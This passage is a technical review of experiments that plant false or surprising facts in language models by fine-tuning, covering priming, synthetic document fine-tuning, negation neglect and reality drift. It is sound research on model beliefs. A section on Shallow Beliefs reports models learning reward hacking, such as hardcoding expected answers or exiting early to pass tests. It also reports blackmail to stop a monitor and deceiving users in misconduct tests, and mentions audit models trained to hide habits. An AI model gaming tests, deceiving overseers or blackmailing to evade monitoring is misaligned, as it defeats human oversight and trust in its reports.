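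The effect was much weaker when the prompt was about a different theme. A model that had learned the vermilion text seldom produced "vermilion" when prompted about countries or jobs, though it did so slightly more often than before.

### Learning the text without the leak

The researchers found two ways to reduce priming while the model still learned the text. One, the stepping-stone method, rewrites the text so that it leads up to the keyword. For example, a text stating that ripe bananas are vermilion is changed to say that they are not yellow but a bright red-orange, or more accurately vermilion. The added words make the keyword much more predictable by the time it appears. For each keyword, the researchers tried this on the four texts that had caused the most priming. The median reduction in priming was 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama.

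Some of this reduction may be regression to the mean, because the researchers picked texts with unusually high scores. But rewording alone reduced priming less, so the lead-up probably helped. A more serious worry is that the score only counts the keyword. After reading about red-orange bananas, a model might start calling other things red or orange, and this would not show up in the score.

The other method, ignore-top-k, undoes the largest 8% of the weight changes after training and keeps the rest. The models still retained the text, even though the largest changes usually matter most, and median priming fell by 96% in PaLM 2, about 70% in Gemma and about 50% in Llama. PaLM 2 also predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Nobody knows why this works. But the result shows that a model can learn an odd claim without applying it everywhere, so most of the priming is a side effect of how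 training changed the weights.

### Association or inference?

If the models were drawing inferences from the vermilion text, their answers about joy should change, and perhaps their answers about emotions and colours in general. Their answers about the colour of sand should not, because it is unrelated to the text. The joy and sand prompts share the form of the question, since both ask for a colour.

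Two further results are evidence against inference as the cause of priming. The researchers considered that an odd claim might leak into unrelated answers because models fail to learn what it implies, so they added its logical consequences to the training text. This reduced the leakage less than stepping stones did. They also put the odd texts in the prompt, told the model to accept them as true and asked for consequences. If priming came from reasoning, this should have produced it, but the link between surprise and priming was much weaker than after training.

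*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* offers a simple model of how association could work. Suppose a model takes one training step on a new fact with subject j and answer a. For another subject h, the model's score for an answer y then changes by

η × [u_y · (u_a − ū)] × [k_j · k_h].

Here η is the learning rate, and k_j and k_h are the internal representations of the two subjects. Each u is the direction the model uses to score an answer, and ū is the average of these directions, weighted by the model's current predictions. The first bracket sets the size of the push towards an answer. The second sets how much of that push reaches the other subject, and it depends only on how much the two representations overlap. As with Qin and colleagues' gradients, whether one fact implies the other makes no difference.

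To test the role of overlap, the paper used invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names that resembled real ones, such as Bergadena, which combines Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes for names, and two more groups combined parts of names with parts of codes. None of these facts contradicted anything. The table shows what happened to the model's existing knowledge after it learned 10,000 of these facts.

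| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities (cosine) | Loss of accuracy on known facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two fragments replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One fragment replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million new facts, the loss was 39 points when the places had name-like names and at most 4 when they had random codes. A model that learns that Bergadena is in Greece also becomes more likely to place Milan in Greece, although the first claim gives no reason to infer the second.

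The formula also suggests that surprising words may leak more because they need a larger total push. The first training step is nearly the same size for expected and surprising words. If the answer directions are at right angles and of equal length, the push towards the right answer is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the answer's current probability. That is 0.9 for an expected word with a probability of 1 in 10 and almost exactly 1 for a surprising word with a probability of 1 in 100,000. But to reach a probability of 90%, training has to multiply the odds of the expected word by 81 and those of the surprising word by about 900,000. If a third of each push, measured in log-odds, reaches another colour prompt, the odds of the keyword there are multiplied by the cube roots of these numbers, which are about 4 and 97.

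If this were the full explanation, priming should increase as the model memorises the text. Priming and memorisation did rise together in PaLM 2 over the first five training steps, but they were not coupled this way in Llama and Gemma. The DeepMind researchers say they don't know the mechanism.

Similar names explain few of the errors that follow updates to real facts. Zhang and colleagues compared the spelling of names in about 139,000 pairs of updated and neighbouring facts. When the names were nearly identical, 64% of the answers about neighbouring facts became wrong. But about 90% of the pairs had names with little in common, and around 35% of the answers for those pairs became wrong too. This result doesn't rule out association, because two capitals with very different names may still have similar representations inside a model.

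Some of the leak may not depend on similarity between prompts. It could come from the shared shift that Palit and colleagues described, which is strongest when the new answers are alike. Repeating a single keyword in batch after batch is an extreme case of such likeness. A uniform shift would multiply the odds of "vermilion" by the same factor after every prompt, including prompts about countries. The weak leak across themes doesn't rule this out, because that comparison counted keywords in generated text, and a word that starts at one in a billion would still be too rare to show up after a thousandfold increase.

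In Palit and colleagues' experiments, the model partly recovered the old facts hidden by such a shift as it continued training on only the new facts. If the same kind of shift causes priming, some of the priming might also fade with longer training. The DeepMind researchers trained on each text only briefly, so their results don't show whether it does.

### Does it matter that the text is false?

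An earlier experiment seems to show that it does. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) trained a PaLM model with 8 billion weights on five absurd claims, one at a time. One was that mammals came to Earth from Uranus 79 million years ago, riding a space toilet. Each claim also had a mundane version, which used the same keywords sensibly, and a version with most of its words scrambled.

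After learning the claim about mammals, the model used "79" for their running speed, the distance they travelled and even their DNA content. The absurd claims primed unrelated answers significantly more than the mundane and scrambled versions did. They also lasted longer. After only ten presentations, the model still remembered some of the keywords 10,000 training steps later. (The memory was easy to remove during training. When Sun and colleagues discarded the smallest 85% of the weight changes every 500 steps, the claim disappeared and the model's main training hardly suffered.)

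The mundane versions control for the keywords but not for surprise, because a sensible sentence also makes its words easier to predict. So the contrast could come from surprise alone. Surprise doesn't easily explain the scrambled versions, whose words are hard to predict but leaked less. Perhaps a word leaks only if the model learns a stable link between it and its context, which scrambled text hardly provides. Five claims are too few to show whether falsehood has any effect beyond surprise.

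The stepping-stone results suggest that surprise matters more than falsity. A text that builds up gradually to the claim that bananas are vermilion is as false as one that states it flatly, but it causes less priming. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which plants facts through many documents, links similar leaks into unrelated answers more generally to training on a narrow range of text.

Still, a surprising word may do more harm when the model was confident of a different one, a case *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* calls a "confident conflict". The DeepMind researchers tested the keyword's probability and the model's uncertainty separately and found that probability was the better predictor, but they did not compare confident and uncertain predictions at the same keyword probability. They also did not compare true and false texts with equally improbable keywords, which would help separate the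 effect of falsehood from that of surprise.

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on either the true outcome or a false outcome of each of 12 recent events, using datasets that were otherwise identical. It measured the model's conduct rather than leaked words. After training on a true outcome, the model gave no more misaligned answers (such as harmful or deceptive ones) to unrelated questions than before. After training on a false one, it often gave more. The increase was largest when the model's activations still favoured the true outcome after training (r = 0.96 on one set of questions).

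Surprise may explain part of this too. The researchers chose events for which the original model strongly favored the true outcome, so the false outcomes were also less expected. When they put the same false outcomes in a coherent story, the model gave fewer misaligned answers for 11 of the 12 events. The story made the false outcome more plausible, but it may also have made it easier to predict, as stepping stones do.

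A falsehood here means a statement that conflicts with what the model has already learned. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that a true update that contradicts what a model has learned looks the same to the model as a false fact. A model trained before an election could therefore treat the real result as false if it had learned to predict a different winner.

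## Thousands of documents asserting one false fact

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that a false outcome usually harmed a model's conduct less when it was part of a coherent story. Synthetic document fine-tuning gives a false fact much more support than a single story does. A language model writes tens of thousands of documents that treat the fact as true, and researchers train another model on them.

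In *Believe It or Not*, Stewart Slocum and others used this method to plant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The model used most of these facts in tasks that didn't mention them and kept to them when challenged. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge held up less well. One model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems, then called the same law false when asked to criticise a text.

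### How the method works

1. Researchers prepare a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, including evidence for it and some of its consequences.
2. A language model lists kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks. It generates ideas for each kind, writes the documents, then criticises and revises them.
3. The researchers put a special tag at the start of each document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
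4. They fine-tune the target model to predict all this text.

One planted fact was that financial traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The description credits the discovery to an invented Dr Elena Marconi, cites a study of 14 million trades, and names a hedge fund that used the effect to improve its predictions by 23%. Hase and colleagues had raised the problem that nobody knows what else should change after an edit, and such descriptions also ease this problem. For example, if gravity followed a different law, the year might have a different length, and the description can specify whether it does.

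The tag keeps the fact from coming up everywhere. For a document with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, training minimises

−Σ log P(xₜ | tag, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The sum leaves out the tag, so the model never learns to produce it but can still use it as a cue that the planted fact is coming. Without the tag and the web pages, models mentioned the planted subject far too often. For example, a model that had learned false trial results for the drug Relyvrio might bring up the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. This resembles the vermilion leak. Using the tag and the web pages reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

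Each fact had 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total, which cost about $80 to generate. The more plausible facts needed only 2,000 to 10,000. It made little difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Stating the fact directly and consistently mattered more than making the documents look realistic.

### Four grades of falsehood

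The researchers sorted the facts by how strongly they conflicted with what the model had learned. The model's cutoff is the date its training text ends.

| Grade | Number of facts | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against the Assad regime in Syria failed in December 2024 | Nothing in the training text |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 | Reports of one event |
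| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge |

The facts in the first row are close to a matched control, because they are false but contradict nothing the model has learned. They are a weak control for the behavioural tests, though, because the researchers chose real events that had surprised people. Even before training, the model rated the false versions, in which those events did not happen, as likely.

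The researchers also planted each fact with a prompt and, separately, with the model editor AlphaEdit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 persuasive prompts, and they kept the one that worked best. AlphaEdit can only replace one object with another, such as 350°F with 450°F, so they had to split each description into single statements. Short statements lost their context, and long ones made the subject hard to isolate. Adding many rewordings did not reliably help. AlphaEdit's poor results in this comparison are therefore weak evidence of how it handles the simple facts it was designed for.

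### Using a fact that nobody mentions

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as how closely a planted fact behaves like one from the model's original training. They test three things: whether the model uses the fact where it is relevant, whether it survives challenge, and whether it looks like a true belief inside the model.

In the first test, one planted fact was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven and asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries. They also asked for a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on baking temperature because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

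Prompts and documents both worked well. The models used most planted facts in practical tasks, though they used egregious ones less often. They also used planted facts in estimates several logical steps removed from them. AlphaEdit mostly failed. The documents were all in English, but the model's answers fitted the planted facts just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Qin and colleagues had found that direct edits to Baichuan rarely carried over from one language to another.

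The false law of gravity shows how far a fact can reach. After learning it, the model changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. We can work out why it should. The planted law is

F = Gm₁m₂ / r³,

so doubling the distance divides the force by eight instead of four. For a planet on a circular orbit around a star of mass M, this force must equal mv²/r, which gives v = √(GM) / r. The time for one orbit, 2πr/v, then grows with r² instead of r^1.5. A planet four times as far from the Sun as the Earth would take 16 years to go round instead of eight. Planets would also be much rarer, because under an inverse cube law a small disturbance can send a planet spiralling into its star or away from it.

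A change in the estimates is therefore orderly spread. But a complete revision would have to explain how the Earth had stayed in orbit for billions of years, and it would require discarding most of astronomy. With a falsehood this basic, even a careful person would have to stop revising at some point.

Some answers that count as using a planted fact may hardly depend on it. The researchers asked for the yearly tuition income of graduate programmes in the north-eastern United States that combine psychology and quantitative finance. If the Fibonacci effect were real, there might be more demand for them. These are three of the models' answers:

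| Planting method | Programmes | Students in each | Tuition | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 14 | 68 | $64,350 | $66 million |
| Prompt | 23 | 20 | $50,000 | $23 million |
| AlphaEdit | 17 | 25 | $55,000 | $23.4 million |

The first estimate also allows for students who drop out and adds $12.7 million from research partnerships. The first two answers cite the Fibonacci effect as a reason for demand and the third doesn't mention it, yet the second and third estimates are almost the same. With only one answer from each model, the higher figure in the first row could be due to chance.

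The researchers also left ambiguous answers out of the count in several tests, which could exaggerate the spread. If 40 out of 100 answers fit the falsehood, 10 fit the truth and 50 are ambiguous, the falsehood's rate is 80% without the ambiguous answers and 40% with them.

Some of the spread may be recall instead of inference, since the documents describe consequences of the fact. In one experiment, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. The model trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as models trained on more varied documents, but did much worse on questions about indirect consequences. Variety may help a model reason from a fact, or it may just mean that more of the tested consequences appear in the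 training text.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training a model on liberal or conservative conversations shifted its answers less on questions further from the training topics, though the shift still affected practical tasks.

### Debate and longer reasoning

In the second test, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. This warning had almost no effect on facts planted by documents, but models that had received the fact in a prompt often dropped it.

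In the Kansas vote, for example, 59% of voters rejected the amendment, but in the planted version it passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted model went back to the true result when warned, while the model trained on documents repeated the false one. When asked to find the error in its answer, the trained model questioned a detail about when an abortion ban took effect, then again concluded that the amendment had passed.

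In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the planted fact over four turns of conversation. The models trained on documents usually held their position and sometimes tried to persuade Sonnet 4, citing details from the invented world. But Sonnet 4 didn't always argue well. In a debate about Kansas, it kept insisting that such a narrow vote could not have changed the law so quickly, and it did not give the real result in the published exchange.

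Showing the model a web search result with the true account substantially reduced its belief in the planted fact, and worked better than arguing against the fact. But a false search result moved the original model about as far in the other direction, so the effect seems to reflect a general tendency to trust what appears in a prompt.

In classical logic, more steps of reasoning give a contradiction more chances to spread. The researchers tested whether longer reasoning would weaken six facts planted in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. They asked for up to 30 steps of thought, demanded more rigorous analysis, told the model to think for between five seconds and a full working day, or fixed the number of tokens it had to use. None of these methods consistently weakened the planted facts. The model changed which claim it favored while reasoning in at most 10% of cases.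 On the question about cakes, it noted that 350°F is common advice and still chose 450°F.

These tests stopped at 1,200 tokens, because beyond that the model only repeated itself. Current models can reason productively for much longer, so they might find more of the conflicts. Size alone did not help, since among models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, the planted facts were at least as firmly fixed in the larger ones as in the smaller ones.

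### What the planted facts look like inside

The third test uses linear probes, which here convert a weighted sum of the model's activations h into a probability:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w holds the weights and b is a constant. The researchers fitted both on 200 statements that placed something in a category, such as company, artist or plant, either correctly or incorrectly. A planted fact passed only if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false.

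Most facts planted by documents passed, except the most egregious ones. Most facts planted by prompt also passed, even though the model gave them up easily when challenged. This kind of probe may therefore detect what a model currently treats as true, which can differ from what it would stick to under pressure.

The researchers then made the test stricter. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics they had not planted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. The planted true facts were a matched control. They came from the same kind of documents as the false ones, so a probe that only detected recent training would misclassify them.

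This probe identified most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. So the falsehoods that contradicted little or nothing were the hardest to distinguish from true facts. The model may represent the others differently from true facts for reasons other than disbelief. For example, the documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe relied partly on features related to how normal something is.

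### A law the model both uses and rejects

The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems. When the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong with the text, it could identify the law as false.

The model must still have had its original knowledge of gravity, and the request to criticise a text made the model use it. Being asked to find an error may also have pushed the model towards rejecting whatever it read. Allen and colleagues' models also contradicted themselves when asked to verify a claim and then to refute it. But the request alone can't explain the result, because models given the same task usually failed to spot the more plausible planted facts.

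The trained model was also not simply pretending. For comparison, the researchers told the original model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did so when asked direct questions, but often stopped when told to examine its reasoning or when a wrong answer would have caused real harm. For facts below the egregious grade, models trained on documents kept to the falsehood much more often in both situations.

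*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* suggests that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that a single question can reveal. Different tests may measure different tendencies. On this view, planting a fact through documents changes many of these tendencies but not all of them, so the belief is compartmentalised and affects only some kinds of answer.

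This may also be why the contradiction does so little damage. The four-line proof of explosion needs P and not-P as premises in the same argument, and a model that uses one law for calculations and the other for criticism rarely uses both in the same argument. When Qwen3-32B did mention both baking temperatures in one line of reasoning, it picked one and continued. Models with planted facts could still write code, hold a debate and make estimates, which GPT-J could not have done after the edit that disabled it.

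### Documents labelled as false

The researchers also tried adding a notice to every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Some notices listed exactly which parts were wrong. The notices weakened the model's belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on its belief in the others, even though the model could recognise the documents as false when asked about them directly.

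*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) reports that documents labelled as fiction plant their central claims too, an effect now known as negation neglect. The researchers who named it tested six invented claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They surrounded each document with several sentences saying that the story was fabricated, then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on the documents. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model answered as if the claims were true.

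| What the model received | Answers that fit the false claim (%) |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5 |
| Fine-tuning, no warning | 92.4 |
| Fine-tuning, with warnings | 88.6 |
| Fine-tuning, with the true account added | 39.9 |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt | 15.3 |

The warnings lowered the rate by only four points. The same model mostly interpreted the warnings correctly when the documents were in its prompt, so the failure comes from how it learns in training.

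The position of the negation makes a large difference. When the researchers wrote documents with sentences like "Ed Sheeran did not win", belief was 0% for one of the two claims they tested and 7% for the other. The second claim was that an invented man was a dentist. The model denied this in answer to open questions, but sometimes filled in "dentist" when given a sentence to complete. When training skipped words related to dentistry, the rate fell to 1.6%. The remaining error looks like the same kind of association that spread the word "vermilion".

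A warning in a separate sentence leaves the false sentence unchanged, so training still raises the probability of "won" after "Ed Sheeran". The model can learn to predict the warning as just another piece of text. When the sentence says "did not win" instead, the model has to predict the denial too.

A model can also learn such documents without accepting the claim. For one claim, the researchers added 150 questions with answers that denied or ignored it. The model then rejected the claim but predicted the documents just as well as before. When they removed the questions and continued training, the model quickly came to believe the claim again. So ordinary training tends to lead the model to accept the claim, even though it can fit the documents without doing so.

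Each of these documents tells a story and denies it, so the training text contains both sides of a contradiction. The model learned the story, and the denials had little effect. It did not come to affirm everything, as it would have if it followed the principle of explosion, by which a contradiction implies every statement.

More familiar signals of falsehood may work better. *gabeorosan's shortform* describes a small informal experiment in which a flat denial had little effect, but naming a known fiction author or quoting a credible expert's denial significantly reduced belief. Slocum and colleagues blocked belief completely by training on conversations in which the model was told to pretend the facts were true. They suggest the model then learned the facts as part of a role. Penman proposes a separate module, trained in advance, that edits the gradients during fine-tuning so that the model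 learns the text in the intended frame.

### Planted beliefs that fail to guide later training

A fact from a model's original training can affect what the model learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether a planted belief does the same. They studied reward hacking, in which a model passes the tests that decide its reward without doing the task. Models that learn to cheat this way can also start to behave badly elsewhere, but earlier work found that they are less likely to do so if the prompt states during training that cheating is acceptable.

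Jose and Stastny tried to give Llama 3.3 70B the same message beforehand. They trained it on about 56,000 documents, with ten times as many tokens as *Believe It or Not* used for each fact. The documents described reward hacking as a way to help developers find flaws in their tests. The model seemed to adopt this belief. It expressed the belief when asked directly, applied it in related tasks and kept to it in debate more often than the original model did. It also approved of examples of its own cheating more often.

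They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The model could pass by making the program exit early or by writing the expected answers into the code. Afterwards, they scored it for misconduct such as deceiving users and framing a colleague. One further test checked whether a model would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, but the documents alone had already raised that score from about 0 to about 0.9. These are the averages without it:

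| Model | Before learning to cheat | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| With documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

The documents were supposed to prevent the increase, but the increase was four times as large with them. A control shows that cheating caused most of this larger increase. When the model with the documents was trained on problems it could not cheat on, its score reached only 0.334.

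With the blackmail test included, the four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, only this one gives so large a gap, so the probability of getting it by chance is 1/126, or about 0.008. Telling the original model in its prompt that cheating was acceptable did keep its misconduct score close to that of models that had never learned to cheat.

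Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override a link the model already had between cheating and bad conduct. To test this, they wrote roughly 19,000 documents that linked cheating in models to a new trait, judging actions by their consequences. Training on these documents alone did not change the model's moral reasoning much. After the model also learned to cheat, it appealed to consequences much more often, while learning to cheat without the documents had no such effect. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also found that documents can affect what a model learns from later training. They trained two models on documents about different sets of values, then gave both the same further training, and the models ended up with different values.

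The two sets of documents in *Shallow Beliefs* differed in size and subject as well as in whether they contradicted an existing link, and all the runs used one model. Jose and Stastny also suspect that the first set strengthened the link it was meant to break. One document in that set opens with a 2016 video of an AI that drove a boat in circles to collect points in a game. It describes the video as a warning, then explains why reward hacking is now welcome. The model may have learned the association from the warning without learning the correction, much as Qwen learned that Ed Sheeran had won a race from documents saying that the story was made up.

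## Models that start taking invented things for real

A model that has learned a false fact from documents may still be able to write code and debate, but tests of those skills can miss other changes. Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, originally gave the Tyrell Corporation, the robot maker in the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real. After the model was trained on documents about a different invented company, that rose to 53%. For Harry Potter, the figure rose from 1% to 55%.

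Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) report these results in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* and call the effect reality drift. The spread is disorderly, because documents about one company have no bearing on Harry Potter. It is also the strongest recent evidence that planting falsehoods can change a model's answers about unrelated things.

### Testing what a model takes for real

The researchers listed 146 people, AI systems, companies, places and objects. Fifty are real, such as penicillin, and 49 come from well-known fiction. The researchers made up the other 47 names, such as Orrenhaus Labs, and checked on the web that nothing matched them.

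They gave the model questions such as "Is Orrenhaus Labs real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of the two possible endings:

belief = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional)).

They used the average probability per token for endings of several tokens, so that longer endings were not at a disadvantage. They then averaged the result over seven wordings and several system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The reality gap is the average belief in real things minus the average belief in made-up ones. Before training, Qwen3-14B's average belief was about 93% for real things and 6% for made-up ones, a gap of 87 points. Reality drift is how much training narrows this gap.

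The score compares only two endings and ignores everything else the model might say. If "real" has a probability of 0.02 and "fictional" 0.01, the belief score is 67%, even though the model would nearly always answer in other words. This is a concern because, for four of the seven wordings, the two endings together usually had a probability below 5%.

So the researchers also let the models answer freely and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the answers. After training, Qwen3-14B treated made-up things as real in 58% of the answers that were clear enough to judge, close to the score of 60% for the same things. For well-known fiction, the figure was 30%, well below the score of 53%. The Tyrell result therefore probably exaggerates how often the model would call that company real, but the drift on made-up things doesn't depend on the scoring method.

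### Documents that teach a hidden habit

The main experiments used documents from AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden habits that is used to test auditing methods. The documents describe PRISM-4, an AI model made by an invented company, Nexus Research. Each set of documents gives PRISM-4 one habit, such as promoting itself or writing the expected answers to tests into its code. Nutter and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-14B for each of four habits.

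On average, belief in Nexus Research and its AI rose from 25% to 95%, and the reality gap shrank from 87 points to 31. Nearly all of the change in the gap came from made-up things, which the models now rated 59% likely to exist. They had lost much of the distinction between real and invented things, but had not become sure that everything exists. The gap shrank by about as much in Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, from 78 points to 23.

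The models' preferences also became weaker. The researchers had each model choose between pairs drawn from 500 items, then fitted a statistical model that gives the probability P of preferring one item to the other. They averaged |2P − 1| over the pairs and multiplied by 100. A model that always picks the same item from a given pair scores 100, and one that picks at random scores 0. Qwen3-14B fell from 65 to 33. If its preferences were equally strong for every pair, it would have gone from choosing the favoured item 83% of the time to 67%.

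A lower score means that the model's choices are less consistent, not that it now likes different things. This is weak evidence about falsehood, because Nutter and colleagues cite a finding that fine-tuning commonly lowers this score. The finding comes from Arcadia Alignment's *your model organisms might be fried*, an informal research note about models deliberately given a flaw for study. They also based the measure partly on that note.

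The loss of capability was smaller. Qwen3-14B's average on tests of science, general knowledge, following instructions and using tools fell from 81% to 75%.

A second stage of training uses conversations to teach AuditBench models to hide the habit. After one version of this training, Qwen3-14B still believed in Nexus Research and treated made-up things as real in 49% of judged answers. After the other, that figure was 4%, but the model also treated Nexus Research and its AI as real in only about half of its answers. So later training can remove nearly all of the drift, though here it also removed much of the planted belief.

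### One plain false fact at a time

The researchers then planted five plain false facts in separate copies of Qwen3-14B. They took the claims and documents from the work on negation neglect, so one copy learned that Ed Sheeran won Olympic gold in the 100 metres, and another that Vesuvius erupted in 2015. These are the averages for both kinds of training:

| Qwen3-14B | Hidden habits: before | Hidden habits: after | False facts: before | False facts: after |
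|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality gap (points) | 87.4 | 31.4 | 87.3 | 67.4 |
| Strength of preferences | 65.3 | 33.4 | 65.3 | 30.6 |
| Capability (%) | 80.7 | 75.1 | 78.9 | 63.6 |

The false facts caused much less drift but did more harm to capability. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the score fell from 62% to 30%, where guessing gives 25%. The reality gap also narrowed from both sides this time, as belief in made-up things rose from 6% to 19% and belief in real ones fell from 93% to 86%.

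If contradiction caused the drift, the ranking should be reversed, because Sheeran's gold medal conflicts with a well-documented event, while the existence of an obscure AI company conflicts with very little. A likelier explanation is that the PRISM-4 documents repeatedly present an unfamiliar name as real, which is the mistake the test measures. Most of the false facts, by contrast, are about real people and places.

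The two training recipes also differed, so the comparison is rough. Each false fact had 10,000 documents, compared with about 40,000 for the animal-welfare habit, and the researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary texts and conversations. They also used a higher learning rate for the false facts, which may explain the greater loss of capability.

The timing of the drift is further evidence that it doesn't simply follow from believing the false facts. Between a quarter and three-eighths of the way through training, the models already gave answers that fitted those facts 84% of the time, and the reality gap was 60 points. By the end, they gave such answers 93% of the time, but the gap had recovered to 67 points. Palit and colleagues saw a similar partial recovery of old facts as training on new ones continued.

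In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained 25 copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. The copies became more inclined to take invented things for real. The test pairs 24 invented things with real things of the same type, such as the invented mineral orrenite with olivine. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between belief in the real things and belief in the invented ones fell from 0.94 to 0.62. Belief in the invented things rose from 0.01 to 0.34, while belief in the real ones hardly changed.

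The gap for well-known fiction shrank much less, from 0.99 before training to 0.93 after it. The models had presumably been exposed to text that describes Hogwarts as fictional, whereas the only evidence that orrenite is invented is its unfamiliarity.

Sutradhar and Roger found no clear loss on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics, so drift can occur without general damage. Drift also didn't increase with the number of falsehoods. A single model that learned roughly a thousand of them, with each one placed in the prompt before its document, still had a gap of 0.84.

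### Moving the change from the base model to the finished one

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and hold conversations. Researchers usually plant facts in the finished model, because planting them earlier would mean repeating the post-training every time. Nutter and colleagues suspected that training a finished model on documents interferes with what it learned in post-training.

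They tested this with a method they call grafting. They train the base model on the documents, record how each weight changes, and add those changes to the finished model:

W_grafted = W_finished + (W_base, after documents − W_base).

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.62 in the finished model. If training the base model on the documents moves its weight to 0.55, grafting adds the 0.05 change to the finished model's weight, making it 0.67. The finished model never trains on the documents.

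The documents are the same as in direct training, but the drift is much smaller. These are the reality gaps, in points:

| Model and training | Before | Trained directly | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, hidden habits | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, hidden habits | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, false facts | 87.3 | 67.4 | 80.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one hidden habit | 83.8 | 77.0 | 79.5 |

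Grafting avoided about two-thirds of the drift in Qwen3-14B and more than three-quarters in Llama. It also preserved more of the models' preferences. After learning the false facts, Qwen3-14B scored 60 for strength of preference with grafting and 31 without it. Grafting also avoided nearly all of the loss of capability. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion weights, drifted little even when trained directly. But that result comes from a single training run, with settings not tuned for the model, and belief in the invented company reached only about 75%, so it is too early to say that larger models drift less.

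Grafting might cause less damage only because it changes the model less. This is a serious possibility in Llama. On a scale of 0 to 100 for how strongly the model shows the habit, direct training raised its score from 27 to 75, while grafting raised it only to 43. But grafted models believed in Nexus Research at least as firmly as directly trained ones. The false facts also allow a fairer comparison. Partway through training, the directly trained models believed the falsehoods about as often as the grafted models did (84% and 82%), but their reality gap was 60 points, compared with 80.5 for the grafted models.

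Results from OLMo 3 32B, whose developers released models from each stage of training, suggest that the reality gap shrinks much more when the weight changes are trained on a model that has already had conversational training. Nutter and colleagues trained one set of weight changes before post-training and others at later stages, then added each set to the finished model. The set from before post-training lowered the gap from 72 points to 70. Each later set lowered it to between 42 and 49, even when trained after only the first stage of post-training.

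One possible reason is that a finished model can get better at predicting raw documents by losing some of its conversational training. The base model has no such training, so the changes it learns can't include that loss. This fits what the researchers suspected, but they did not test it directly.

They also trained a Qwen3-14B base model on the documents about animal welfare and then post-trained it. The resulting model gave a probability of about 95% that Nexus Research and its AI were real, but its belief in made-up things was only five points higher than that of a comparison model trained on ordinary web text. So a model can accept the planted falsehood with almost no drift. It is less clear whether the post-training prevented the drift or reversed it, and this post-training was much shorter than a commercial model's. The model also showed the habit less strongly than the models trained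 directly or by grafting.

The amount of training had little effect on the drift. For the optimism habit, Qwen3-14B showed a gap of 35 points after half a pass through the documents and 37 after four passes. Varying the learning rate by a factor of 20 changed the gap by only about five points.

Mathematics was much more sensitive. Another experiment trained all the weights of a finished model. The model scored 87% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at the lowest learning rate and at most 4% at the highest. The documents were the same at both rates, so their falsity can't explain the difference.

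### A tag that confines the drift

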